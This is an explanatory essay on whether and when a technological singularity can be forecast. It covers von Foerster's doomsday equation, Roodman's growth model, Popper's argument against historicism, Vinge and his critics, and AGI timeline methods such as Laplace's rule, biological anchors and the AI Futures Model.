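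People have argued since 1960 about how serious von Foerster and his co-authors were. The date was von Foerster's 115th birthday. The fitted value of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but the margin of error was five and a half years, so the fit could not justify choosing a particular day. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported at the time that he presented his case with earnest and scholarly equations. The historian Alan MacEachern, who has read his papers, notes that von Foerster had trained as a stage magician, never publicly revealed the joke and never wrote about population again. In the drafts, humanity would "choke" to death, which he and his co-authors changed to the funnier "be squeezed". Von Foerster himself once mistook a joking letter, sent to him by *Science*, for an attack. He wrote a withering reply, then hurriedly revised it when he learned that the letter was in jest.

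He does seem to have been serious about birth control, since the paper proposes cutting the birth rate by about half. A reply to critics followed in 1962, titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection describes what happens if a trend continues, whereas a forecast also claims that it will continue. If the 1960 paper is read as a projection, it isn't refuted if the predicted Friday passes uneventfully, but knowing when a singularity will come requires a forecast.

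### Kurzweil's stacked S-curves

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, with slow early progress, then rapid growth, then a plateau. But he argues that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes, and that the whole series keeps rising exponentially. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. He dates human-level AI to 2029 and the singularity, which he describes as a merger of human and machine intelligence, to 2045.

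Suppose that each new technology improves performance tenfold before it levels off. If each takes ten years, performance rises tenfold every decade, which is ordinary exponential growth. If each takes only nine-tenths as long as the one before, the durations are 10, 9, 8.1 years and so on. However many technologies there are, the total never exceeds 100 years, so an endless series of them would take performance to infinity within a century. Stacked S-curves are compatible with both outcomes.

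Fisher and Severini describe Kurzweil's overall pattern as exponential, so 2045 is the year when a rising curve passes a level he considers decisive, not a year when anything becomes infinite. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he chose that year because he extrapolated that the machine intelligence created in it would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote.

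Such a date is more robust than von Foerster's in one respect, because a large error in the decisive level shifts it by relatively little. If capacity doubles every year, it takes 20 years to grow a millionfold, and someone who has set the level a thousand times too low is wrong by only ten years. An error in the growth rate matters more, since the same millionfold growth takes 40 years if capacity doubles every two years. The weak point is the claim that passing the level will transform the world. A forecaster can read from a chart of computing power when a computer will perform as many operations per second as a brain, but not whether anyone will know how to make it think.

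The law also does not explain why a successor should be ready each time an old technology reaches its limits. This has happened several times in computing, which is some evidence that it will happen again. But Kurzweil extends his law back through the evolution of brains and the origin of life to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang. For this longer history, he plots milestones that someone has to select. People remember recent events better than remote ones and divide them more finely, so a list of "the most important events" is likely to suggest acceleration even if the true rate never changed.

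### Roodman's model of economic history

The most careful work in this tradition is *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), by the economist David Roodman for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Roodman replaced population with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he thinks it better indicates the capacity to innovate. His series begins in 10,000 BCE with $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars) and ends in 2019 with about $74 trillion. On a suitable scale, the points lie close to a straight line that reaches infinity in 2047, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from it.

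Roodman also gave a reason to expect this shape. Economists commonly treat output as the product of labour, capital, skills and technology. Imagine an economy with one unit of each, producing one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double them all. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input grows from 2 to 6 and output grows ninefold, to 36. If the process continues, output grows 49-fold in the generation after that.

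The acceleration comes from technology, because everyone can use the same idea at once. Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids an explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much a society invests in it. Roodman considers this implausible, since richer societies do more research. When he let technology respond to investment like everything else, the model economy either exploded or decayed. It exploded under a broad range of plausible assumptions, sometimes even when new ideas became harder to find.

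Von Foerster's smooth curve does not account for shocks such as plagues and wars, so Roodman added a random element, using the mathematics that financial economists apply to share prices. In his model, the economy tends to grow faster the larger it is, but chance pushes it up or down at every moment, and these shocks affect later growth. He ran the model thousands of times from the same starting point. Of twenty simulated histories beginning in 10,000 BCE, one exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had not by 5000 CE. The median date of explosion was 1527.

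Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity possible rather than inevitable, but it did not. Starting from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and a probability of 1 in 10⁶⁹ that no explosion ever comes. Nobody should believe that probability about the real world, and Roodman does not ask anyone to. His range covers the accidents of history and errors in estimating the model's constants, but not the possibility that the model has the wrong form.

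Roodman tested for this by fitting the model to the data up to each point in turn and comparing its simulations with what came next. If the model were right, the real values should have been spread evenly across the simulated range. But three values in a row, for 1820, 1870 and 1913, were above the 90th percentile, so the industrial revolution was more of a break than the model allows. All four values since 1990 were low in the range.

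Growth since 2019 continues that pattern. The straight line implies that world output would rise by about two-thirds between 2019 and 2026. It actually grew roughly 3 percent a year, which adds up to less than a quarter. A few slow years can't refute a model that includes chance, but a curve of this shape growing at only 3 percent a year in 2026 would not reach infinity until the 2080s.

Roodman himself doubted that the exercise gave him much insight into the future, and he treats 2047 as a property of the model. He regards infinity as a sign that human development is unstable, and thinks another economic explosion is likely if the long-run pattern continues, most plausibly through AI.

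### A Tuesday in 2034

Cam Pedersen's half-joking blog post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) fits hyperbolas to five series of data about AI and arrives at 18 July 2034, with a countdown in milliseconds. The series are scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test; the amount of AI text a dollar buys; the intervals between major model releases; the share of code that AI writes; and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. For each series, Pedersen looked for a date at which the curve would reach infinity that fitted the data better than any earlier or later date. Four had no such date, because the fit kept improving as the assumed date moved later and the hyperbola flattened into a straight line.

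The exception was the count of papers on emergence, so the date is a forecast of when researchers' interest in that subject would become infinite. A reader later found three errors in the MMLU scores, but correcting them did not change the date at all.

Pedersen concludes that machines are improving steadily while people's excitement accelerates. The data don't support the claim about machines. A test score can't exceed 100 percent, so it could never follow a hyperbola to infinity, however fast AI improved. Pedersen also took the logarithm of the text-per-dollar figures before fitting them, so a straight line on that scale means exponential improvement.

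### How far the date moves when the equation changes

Even a series that really is accelerating gives a fragile date, because a small change in the exponent moves it so far. Write the exponent as 1 + ε, where ε (epsilon) is zero for exponential growth:

dx/dt = kx^(1+ε)

with x = 1 at the start. For any ε above zero, the solution is x = (1 − εkt)^(−1/ε), and it reaches infinity at t = 1/(εk). The table uses k = 0.1 per year, so every curve starts out growing at 10 percent a year.

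| ε | Size after 2 years | Size after 5 years | Year of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.250 | 2.000 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.235 | 1.778 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1.224 | 1.670 | 100 |
| 0 | 1.221 | 1.649 | never |

After five years, a curve that becomes infinite in year 100 is about 1 percent above one that never does, which is too little to measure. If a forecaster estimates ε at 0.1, with a possible error of 0.1 either way, the curve could become infinite as early as 50 years from now, or never.

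A longer record helps, because the curves separate over time. With nearly two thousand years of data, von Foerster's group could estimate their exponent to within about 1 percent, but that precision assumes that one equation held throughout. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the population record from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth was close to exponential at first and became hyperbolic only around 1700, with the fitted curve reaching infinity in 2030. If so, most of the two thousand years came before the hyperbolic growth began.

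Other exponents may do nearly as well. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a curve that reaches infinity in 2100, with k = 1.17, also fits the population data reasonably well. This date is 73 years later than the original, more than thirteen times the margin of error in the 1960 paper. That margin measures how much the data scatter around a curve of the chosen form, but does not account for the possibility that the form is wrong.

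A hyperbola fitted to growth data also has to reach infinity after the last observation, since no real data set contains an infinite value. Anyone who refits the curve after a predicted date has failed will therefore get a new date that is still in the future. A fairer test is whether the date stays the same as new data come in. If growth is really exponential or slower, the date will tend to move later.

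### What a fitted infinity can mean

Population and output can't be infinite, so a growth pattern that reaches infinity on a certain date has to break before then. The date is the latest the pattern could end, and it may end much sooner. World population fell below von Foerster's curve more than thirty years before the predicted date because growth slowed, without a crisis.

The equation does not describe what happens after the break. Roodman considered several possibilities. New inventions take time to spread, and adding this delay to a model makes output very large instead of infinite. Technology might also reach limits, in which case growth would stabilize. When he added natural resources that economic growth uses up, output rose sharply as before and then collapsed. Two forecasters could therefore agree on Roodman's equation, his data and the year 2047, and still disagree about whether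 the world economy will by then be a hundred times larger or have collapsed.

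## The view that new knowledge cannot be foreseen

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that a trend which has lasted for hundreds or even thousands of years may change within a decade. His example was population growth, three years before von Foerster's group published their formula. A careful extrapolator can accept this warning against treating a trend as a law of nature. But in his preface, Popper argues more radically that history depends on discoveries, which nobody can know before somebody makes them. This argument would apply even to a trend whose causes everyone understood.

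### Popper's five steps

Popper used the word "historicism" for theories that claim to find laws or patterns in history and to predict its course from them. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, names Plato, Hegel, Marx and Spengler among the thinkers Popper had in mind. Popper had worked out most of *The Poverty of Historicism* by 1935, but at first he thought he had shown only that historicism was a poor method. In the 1957 preface, which *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes at length, he claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons".

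1. The growth of human knowledge has a strong influence on history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that predicts as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicists are aiming at something impossible.

Few people would dispute step 1, which McDonough illustrates with antibiotics. Step 2 is the decisive one, and Mises Wire's reason for it is that people who could predict a future piece of knowledge would already have it.

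Suppose people know today that tomorrow they will discover some fact p, for example that a certain mould kills bacteria. Nobody can know something false, so if they will know p tomorrow, p is true. Anyone who draws that inference already knows p today and so cannot discover it tomorrow.

Similar reasoning applies to probabilities. The chance that scientists will know p by 2035 can't be higher than the chance that p is true. So a forecaster who gives an 80 percent chance that scientists will have learned by 2035 that today's methods are enough for human-level AI must think it at least 80 percent likely that those methods are enough. This requirement is demanding, but people can meet it, because they often believe things long before anyone establishes them. Generations of mathematicians expected Fermat's last theorem to be true before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s.

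Popper admitted that his case for step 2 fell short of a proof, but said he had one elsewhere, which he published in 1982 in *The Open Universe*. Its conclusion is that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results, and he extended this to whole societies of predictors. Like Wolpert's theorems, it applies only to forecasters who are part of what they are forecasting. A teacher can often predict what a pupil will work out next week, and a machine far ahead of human researchers might be able to predict their discoveries in the same way.

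McDonough traces Popper's confidence in step 2 to his belief that the world is more like a cloud than a clock. The step doesn't depend on that belief, because even in a deterministic world nobody could know today what people will first learn tomorrow.

### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with an imagined conversation in the Stone Age. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that he has just invented the wheel himself, so nobody will invent it later.

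The example works so well because a wheel is simple, and a good description is nearly enough to build one. Most inventions need much more work after they have been described. Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines four centuries before anyone flew an aeroplane. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine specifies what the machine would do but not how to build it, so Good could predict one without inventing it. MacIntyre's argument applies to radically new concepts, and he accepted that much of social life is predictable. People know, for instance, that they will catch more colds in winter, whether or not they know why.

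### What a forecaster can still say

Popper allowed predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, and he said that his argument applied to historical developments only so far as the growth of knowledge might influence them. He therefore claimed less than the journalist Samuel Brittan, whom Popper's publisher, Routledge, quotes as saying that the book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology". *Can we predict the future course of history?* compares Popper's position with a distinction made by Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history. Turchin calls an unconditional statement about the future a prophecy. By that standard, Kurzweil's date of 2045 is a prophecy, while a statement about what will happen if computing power keeps doubling is a testable prediction.

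Even so, Popper moves too quickly from step 2 to step 3. People can't know in advance what they will discover, but they may know that they will discover something, and roughly how much difference it will make. Suppose 30 drugs for the same disease are in trials, each with an independent 10 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent, although the best guess about any particular drug is that it will fail. The chip industry relied on forecasts like this for years. In its official roadmap, it set targets up to fifteen years ahead and marked in red those that nobody yet knew how to reach. Engineers later reached many of the red targets.

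Forecasts like these need a record of similar discoveries. They also assume that there is something to find, which may be false. Centuries of effort, for example, have never produced a perpetual motion machine. According to Fisher and Severini, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected superintelligence on the condition that current trends continue and that superintelligence is technically possible. He thought both conditions were likely but not certain.

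McDonough uses Malthus to illustrate Popper's argument. Malthus predicted mass starvation based on population growth and the resources of his day, and he couldn't have known what people would later learn about producing food. But his mistake was assuming they would learn too little to matter. Someone who expected farming to keep improving, without any idea how, would have made a better forecast. The example shows that a forecaster shouldn't treat knowledge as fixed, which is a weaker conclusion than Popper's.

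This view also creates a difficulty for sceptics about AI. Anyone who is sure that machines will never match human intelligence is predicting that nobody will find a way round the present obstacles, which is also a prediction about the growth of knowledge.

Other critics have attacked the argument on different grounds. In a 1978 article, the philosopher Peter Urbach questioned whether any of Popper's arguments against historicism was valid. McDonough points out that step 1 is about human knowledge in general and step 2 only about scientific knowledge. He concludes that the argument refutes Marx, who claimed to have a science of history, but not Spengler, who relied on intuition, though this doesn't show that Spengler's intuitions were right. Herbert Marcuse objects in his hostile review, *Historical Laws*, that Popper described historicism selectively so that he could link it to totalitarianism,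 which may be fair but doesn't affect step 2.

Several writers have used Popper's argument against forecasts of a singularity. Perone, in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, objects to presenting Kurzweil's predictions as science, with exponential laws replacing the old laws of history. He accepts them as personal views of the future, and even thinks such views important. Fisher and Severini report that the systems theorist Graeme Donald Snooks also accused Kurzweil of unscientific historicism. But Snooks wanted a more dynamic model, so he evidently thought that a better theory could succeed where Kurzweil's had failed, which Popper would have denied. The economist Daron Acemoglu is closer to Popper in practice. He limited his estimates of AI's economic effects to the next ten years, and was sceptical of anyone who looked further ahead.

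### Vinge's wall

Popper's argument applies to every period of history, because people have always been about to learn something, while Vinge's is about a single event. Fisher and Severini report that in 1983 Vinge was already more certain that a singularity would come than of how it would come about. He wrote that the route "cannot yet be predicted" but was "not important". Popper's argument does not rule out this kind of forecast.

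By 1993 Vinge also had his window of 2005 to 2030, based on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He describes a 1992 workshop where most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of that power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case computers might be ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap closes in 20 years and a ten-billionfold gap in 66. The date therefore depended on how much computing a neuron does, which nobody knew. Vinge acknowledged this and added that if the second minority was right, there might never be a singularity.

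Vinge made no such extrapolation for the period after a singularity. He said science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". So far, all discoveries have been made by human minds, which human forecasters understand fairly well. After a singularity, the minds making discoveries would be greater than the forecaster's. Vinge thought that many people underestimate the difference because they imagine a human mind running very fast, which he called weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would differ in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight.

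Vinge thus gave a range of dates for an event that he thought might surprise even the researchers who caused it. These positions are compatible, just as seismologists can estimate the chance of a large earthquake on a fault within thirty years but can't give a warning the day before. Vinge (2005) similarly compares the precursors of a hard takeoff to those of an avalanche or an earthquake.

Vinge also suggested signs to look for in the meantime. In 1998 he imagined having to explain in 2050 why no singularity had happened. His favourite explanation was that the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power. Exponential progress in chips would then bring only linear progress in what computers can do, and large software projects would keep failing. A sign that events were heading the other way would be engineers giving up on specifying every step of a large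 system and turning to non-deterministic, biological methods. In that case, he wrote, the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms in "ten or fifteen years".

Vinge's 1998 speculation, which he called errant, was a good forecast. In 2012, a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the strongest AI systems since then have been networks that researchers train rather than program line by line. Neural networks already existed in 1998, which made the guess easier, but Vinge correctly predicted the kind of method that would succeed without having to invent it.

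### The chess reply

Vinge's wall rests on the idea that a mind can't predict what a much greater mind will do. In his best-known reply, *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov playing chess against a much weaker opponent. Yudkowsky can't predict Kasparov's moves, since anyone who could do that reliably would play as well as Kasparov does. But he can predict with great confidence that Kasparov will win.

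Chess ratings put numbers on this. On the Elo scale, a player rated d points above an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. A person can use the formula without knowing how the pieces move.

The forecast is easy because everyone knows what Kasparov wants. If he had secretly decided to lose, an onlooker who assumed he was trying to win would be wrong, and more reliably so the better Kasparov was at chess. Someone who knows only that a machine is extremely capable can predict that it will tend to achieve its goals, but can predict almost nothing about what the world will then look like.

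The rules of chess are also known and fixed. Outside chess, nobody has a complete list of possible actions, and a greater mind might use a law of nature that people haven't discovered. That would make it even more likely to win, but the forecaster would know less about how it would win and nothing about the side effects, which could matter more to bystanders than the result.

The reply is weaker still if there are several such minds. For two players of equal strength the formula gives 0.5, which doesn't help pick a winner. And some games don't reward extra skill. Two competent players always draw at noughts and crosses, and nobody can be good at tossing a fair coin. A forecaster would need to know which parts of the world reward extra skill, as chess does.

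The programmer Hal Finney (1998) had earlier made a more modest version of this reply. He suggested that people might be like ants to such minds and still predict some simple things about how those minds behave, as ants do with humans. A dog is perhaps a better example, since it can learn that its owner comes home at six without knowing what an office is.

### Hanson's commentators

In 1998 Yudkowsky had taken the opposite view. Asked what life would be like after the singularity, he answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He was contributing to an exchange organised by the economist Robin Hanson, who explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea and 13 did. Vinge then replied to them, and a two-week public discussion followed.

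Vinge was used to hearing that human-level machines were impossible, but this group most often objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He had compared people's understanding of such minds to a goldfish's understanding of people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all. Humans can, so they could grasp in general terms how a greater mind works, if perhaps slowly. He thought the future would get gradually harder to foresee the further ahead people looked, as it always has, rather than become unknowable at a certain point, as Vinge believed.

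Others argued that familiar constraints would still apply. Max More, a philosopher, thought that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and companies that work at their own pace, so even a sudden leap in intelligence would change the world gradually. Hanson added that a faster or cleverer mind would make some kinds of work cheaper, but only once. Output would jump, but he saw no reason for output to keep growing faster afterwards. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed to limits on any mind, which almost certainly couldn't send a signal faster than light or copy an unknown quantum state. He considered a future predictable to some extent if there are grounds for thinking some outcomes more likely than others.

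The most certain of these constraints are the least informative about the aftermath of a singularity. The speed of light, for example, rules out very little that matters to people on Earth. More's economic constraints would narrow the possibilities much further if they held, but they depend on the machines continuing to need people. Vinge doubted that they would, and thought that superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure.

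The chess reply lacks a known goal, which Bostrom supplies. He argued that a superintelligence would have the values its makers gave it, unless they made a serious mistake, and the power to shape the world accordingly. Predicting the distant future would then mainly require knowing what the makers valued. Such a prediction is only as reliable as the makers' ability to avoid that mistake, and the argument doesn't establish which group will build a superintelligence first.

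In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued for some years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He told Hanson that he had no decisive argument for the stronger claim that such minds would be unknowable. He still found that claim intuitive, but had come to see more merit in a level-headed view. He suggested that the conscious part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, but have extraordinarily good intuitions to draw on. He also thought that if the takeoff was soft, speculating about such minds would be a matter of life and death, which would make little sense unless people could learn something from it.

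Hanson was not satisfied, and wrote in the *Singularity* thread that he had been wrong to assume Vinge had a specific enough concept in mind to keep a discussion focused. But the weaker claim matters for prediction, because if the aftermath is merely harder to understand than earlier periods, a forecaster may still be able to give useful odds on some of it.

### Which of the four questions remain open

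The question of what follows a singularity is the only one of the four that this view makes unanswerable, at least in detail. The aftermath would consist largely of discoveries that nobody has made yet, and minds better at discovery than ours would make them. A forecaster who knew what those minds wanted could say something about the general direction, and physics would rule out a few possibilities.

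Whether a singularity will come is a question about whether a discovery will be made, so people can hold a reasonable opinion on it despite Popper's argument. The argument does count against being certain that a singularity will come or that it won't.

Predicting the date is more complicated, because it depends on what still has to happen. If engineers only need to build more of what they already know how to build, a forecaster has to predict investment and construction, and Popper's argument mostly does not apply. If an essential idea is missing, nobody can work out from its content when it will be discovered. The only guide is how long comparable ideas have taken in the past.

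If a singularity depends on an idea no one has had yet, its suddenness is harder to foresee than its date. An idea that required a new generation of chips would take years to have much effect, whereas one that worked on existing computers could spread within days. A forecaster who doesn't know the idea can't be sure which kind it will be.

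## The view that odds can be given without a date

A forecaster who can't tell what kind of discovery is coming can still say how likely each kind is. On this view, Laplace's demon is the wrong standard, because a forecaster can give useful odds on artificial general intelligence (AGI) within ten years without knowing how anyone will build it. AGI means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and the odds depend a good deal on how one makes that definition precise. Laplace also supplied the simplest method for calculating such odds.

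### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose someone knows only that an event has not happened in any of n trials. Laplace assumed that the event has the same unknown probability, p, in every trial, and that before the first trial every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Statisticians call the second assumption a uniform prior.

For a known p, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p gives 1/(n + 1). In the same way, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of m more failures after n have occurred, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is therefore

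m / (n + m + 1)

Researchers usually date the field of AI to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If each of the 70 years since then counts as a failed attempt at AGI, the rule gives a probability of 10/81, or about 12 percent, for the next ten years and about 41 percent for the next fifty.

Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. Taking recorded history as five thousand years, he put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. The rule uses only the number of past sunrises, and Laplace added that anyone who understood what causes day and night would be far more confident.

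### Davidson's repair

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found that the rule gives absurd results at the start of the record. In 1956 it would have given a 50 percent chance of AGI within a year and 91 percent within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of each trial, falling to 83 percent with two-year trials and rising to 99 percent with one-month trials. After seventy years the length hardly matters (one-month trials give 12.5 percent for the next decade), but the rule's too-high starting probability still inflates the result.

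Davidson, who was writing for Open Philanthropy, as Roodman had, kept Laplace's method but let the forecaster choose four inputs:

- the chance of success on the first trial, which Laplace's prior sets at one half;
- how quickly failures lower that chance;
- the year in which counting starts;
- what counts as a trial.

If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/N, the formula with Davidson's preferred setting for the second input becomes m/(N + n + m − 1). Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. Choosing N = 300 instead has the same effect as adding 298 failed years to the record before 1956.

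The table shows the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. The odds calculated from the end of 2020 are Davidson's, apart from rounding. The last column applies the same formula after six more years without AGI.

| Chance assumed for the first year | Odds from the end of 2020 | Odds from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
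| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Davidson looked at other long efforts to choose the first-year chance. He listed eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, in a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out fields that failed. Allowing for those failures, he thought a 25 percent chance of success within a century was reasonable, which corresponds to a first-year chance of 1/300. There is better data on mathematical conjectures, and mathematicians resolve about one in 170 of the open ones each year, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. Davidson chose 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and called all his arguments for these numbers fairly weak.

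If the chance of AGI in the first year was 1/300, his method lowers the annual chance only to 1/370 after seventy years of failure. The long wait is therefore weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. People who give it very low odds must be relying mostly on a belief that it was always going to take centuries.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Besides years, Davidson counted each 1 percent increase in the total amount of AI research done, and each 1 percent increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4 percent when he counted years, 8 percent when he counted research and 15 percent when he counted computation. The last two were higher because research and computation were growing fast, which put an unusually large number of trials before 2036. He gave each of the three methods a weight of 30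 percent and gave the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The result was about 8 percent, and other choices he found plausible gave results from 1 to 18 percent.

Computation has grown faster than Davidson cautiously assumed when he put the cost of the largest training run of 2036 at $100 million. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) estimate that the leading runs already cost $100 million to $1 billion. In Davidson's framework, this means that more trials have failed than he expected, which lowers the estimated chance per trial, but rapid growth also brings more trials in each coming year.

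The obvious objection is that AI research does not consist of independent attempts with a constant chance of success. Davidson compared his results with models in which researchers must complete several steps one after another. Those models gave much lower odds in the early years, but after a few decades their odds were within a factor of two of his, because the models include no assumption about how many steps remain.

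He acknowledged a more serious weakness, which is that the method ignores all evidence about how close AI has come. In 2021 he thought this made its short-term odds too high. It now probably makes them too low, because the method treats 2026, when AI was measurably speeding up AI research, as the same kind of failed year as 1957.

### Biological anchors

A forecaster can use some of that missing evidence by estimating how much computation AGI needs and when someone will be able to afford it. The best-known attempt, Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), also written at Open Philanthropy, compares AI with biology. Its method is roughly as follows.

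1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does. A central figure is 10¹⁵ operations per second, though estimates differ by orders of magnitude.
2. Use biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train an equally capable machine. A brain running for thirty years performs about 10²⁴ operations, while all the nervous systems in evolutionary history together performed perhaps 10⁴¹. Several anchors between these extremes suppose an artificial network about as powerful as a brain and ask how much practice it would need.
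3. Give each anchor a weight. According to Epoch AI, Cotra spread 90 percent over the anchors and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them are much too low.
4. Estimate how fast better algorithms will reduce the requirement.
5. Estimate the largest training run anyone will pay for in each year, from the price of computation and the likely budgets.
6. The probability for a given year is the share of the weighted range that someone could afford by then.

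OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ operations, for around $4.6 million. If computation became a hundred times cheaper, $100 billion would buy a little under 10³⁰ operations. That is several hundred thousand times the amount in a human lifetime, but less than a hundred-billionth of the amount needed to repeat evolution. The probability therefore depends mostly on how the forecaster spreads the weights between those extremes, and on step 4.

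Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of about 2050 for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. In 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040, as progress in algorithms and growth in training budgets had both exceeded the original assumptions. Sarma and colleagues report that putting newer trends into models of this kind gives central estimates around 2030. Cotra has kept revising, writing in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that January forecasts of AI's software engineering ability already felt much too conservative a month later. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the 2020 report with foreseeing that larger training runs would drive progress, but finds its headline date no longer plausible.

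So the structure held up better than the numbers. As with Kurzweil's 2045, a wrong threshold matters less the faster computation grows. A thousandfold error shifts the date by a little over four years if the largest training runs keep growing about fivefold a year, as they have since 2010, but by seventeen years if budgets stop rising and growth falls to 50 percent a year. Sarma and colleagues raise a deeper problem. They point out that the method assumes, but does not show, that a machine with enough computation will become generally intelligent.

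### The AI Futures Model

Since 2020, researchers have gained a more direct measure of progress in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, extends the trend in this measure instead of comparing machines with brains.

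The model's inputs include the time-horizon record and projections of the leading AI company's computing power and number of researchers. From these it calculates effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The forecaster must also guess what time horizon an AI would need to replace all the company's programmers. Nobody knows this, and the group's discussion allows for horizons from a month to a hundred years, measured at an 80 percent success rate.

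The simulation then passes through three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, which lets the company set up experiments faster. But coding soon stops being the main constraint, because the company has limited computing power for running the experiments. In the second stage, AI improves at what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. This makes each experiment more valuable. In the third, AI does all the research on its own successors.

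Throughout, better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, while new ideas become harder to find. Whether there is an intelligence explosion depends on which effect is stronger. The group summarises the balance with a ratio, b, which is the time each doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous one took, assuming that only research taste improves. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months when b is 0.7 and 13 years when b is 1.2. At 0.7, even an endless series of doublings would take only 20 months. In the model's median case b is about 1.2, but in 38 percent of simulations it is below 1. Growing supplies of computing power can still speed up progress when b is above 1.

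The percentages come from a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a random value for each uncertain quantity from a range the forecaster has chosen, then simulates history with those values. The probability that something happens by a given year is the share of many such runs in which it does. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, AI went from replacing a company's programmers to superintelligence within one year in 26 percent of runs, and within three years in 43 percent. In other runs the intelligence explosion stalled until more computing power became available. Lifland then raised the two figures to 30 and 60 percent, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production.

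A wide spread of outcomes can still miss the actual one if every run has the same fault, a danger that Frigg and colleagues described for weather and climate models. The group's previous model had two such faults. It did not properly allow for software improvements getting harder to find, and a bug made it exaggerate how much early AI would speed up research. Correcting these and other weaknesses moved the median date for fully automated coding three to five years later, and the group says the corrections changed its views more than the new evidence about AI did.

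The next surprise was in the opposite direction. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred from METR's study of Anthropic that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Less than three months earlier, even their new model's most aggressive set of simulations had given less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speed-up by then. They then discarded every simulated history that did not match the new estimate and recalculated the odds from the rest.

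This is a sound way to learn from evidence if the model is right. But fewer than 400 of the 10,000 simulated histories would remain, all from the extreme end of the range. A surprise that large is also a reason to suspect the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion.

### AI systems as forecasters

Forecasters can now also ask an AI system for the odds. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that companies build such systems by taking a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and adding a program that guides it through lengthy research. The blog's author asked one for the odds that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8 worth of computing, it cited 212 sources and gave a 7 percent chance, mainly because several unlikely things would all have to happen.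 A rival system gave 8.8 percent. A human superforecaster, someone with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, gave 5 to 10 percent. The agreement is encouraging, but forecasters who draw on the same literature can all make the same mistake.

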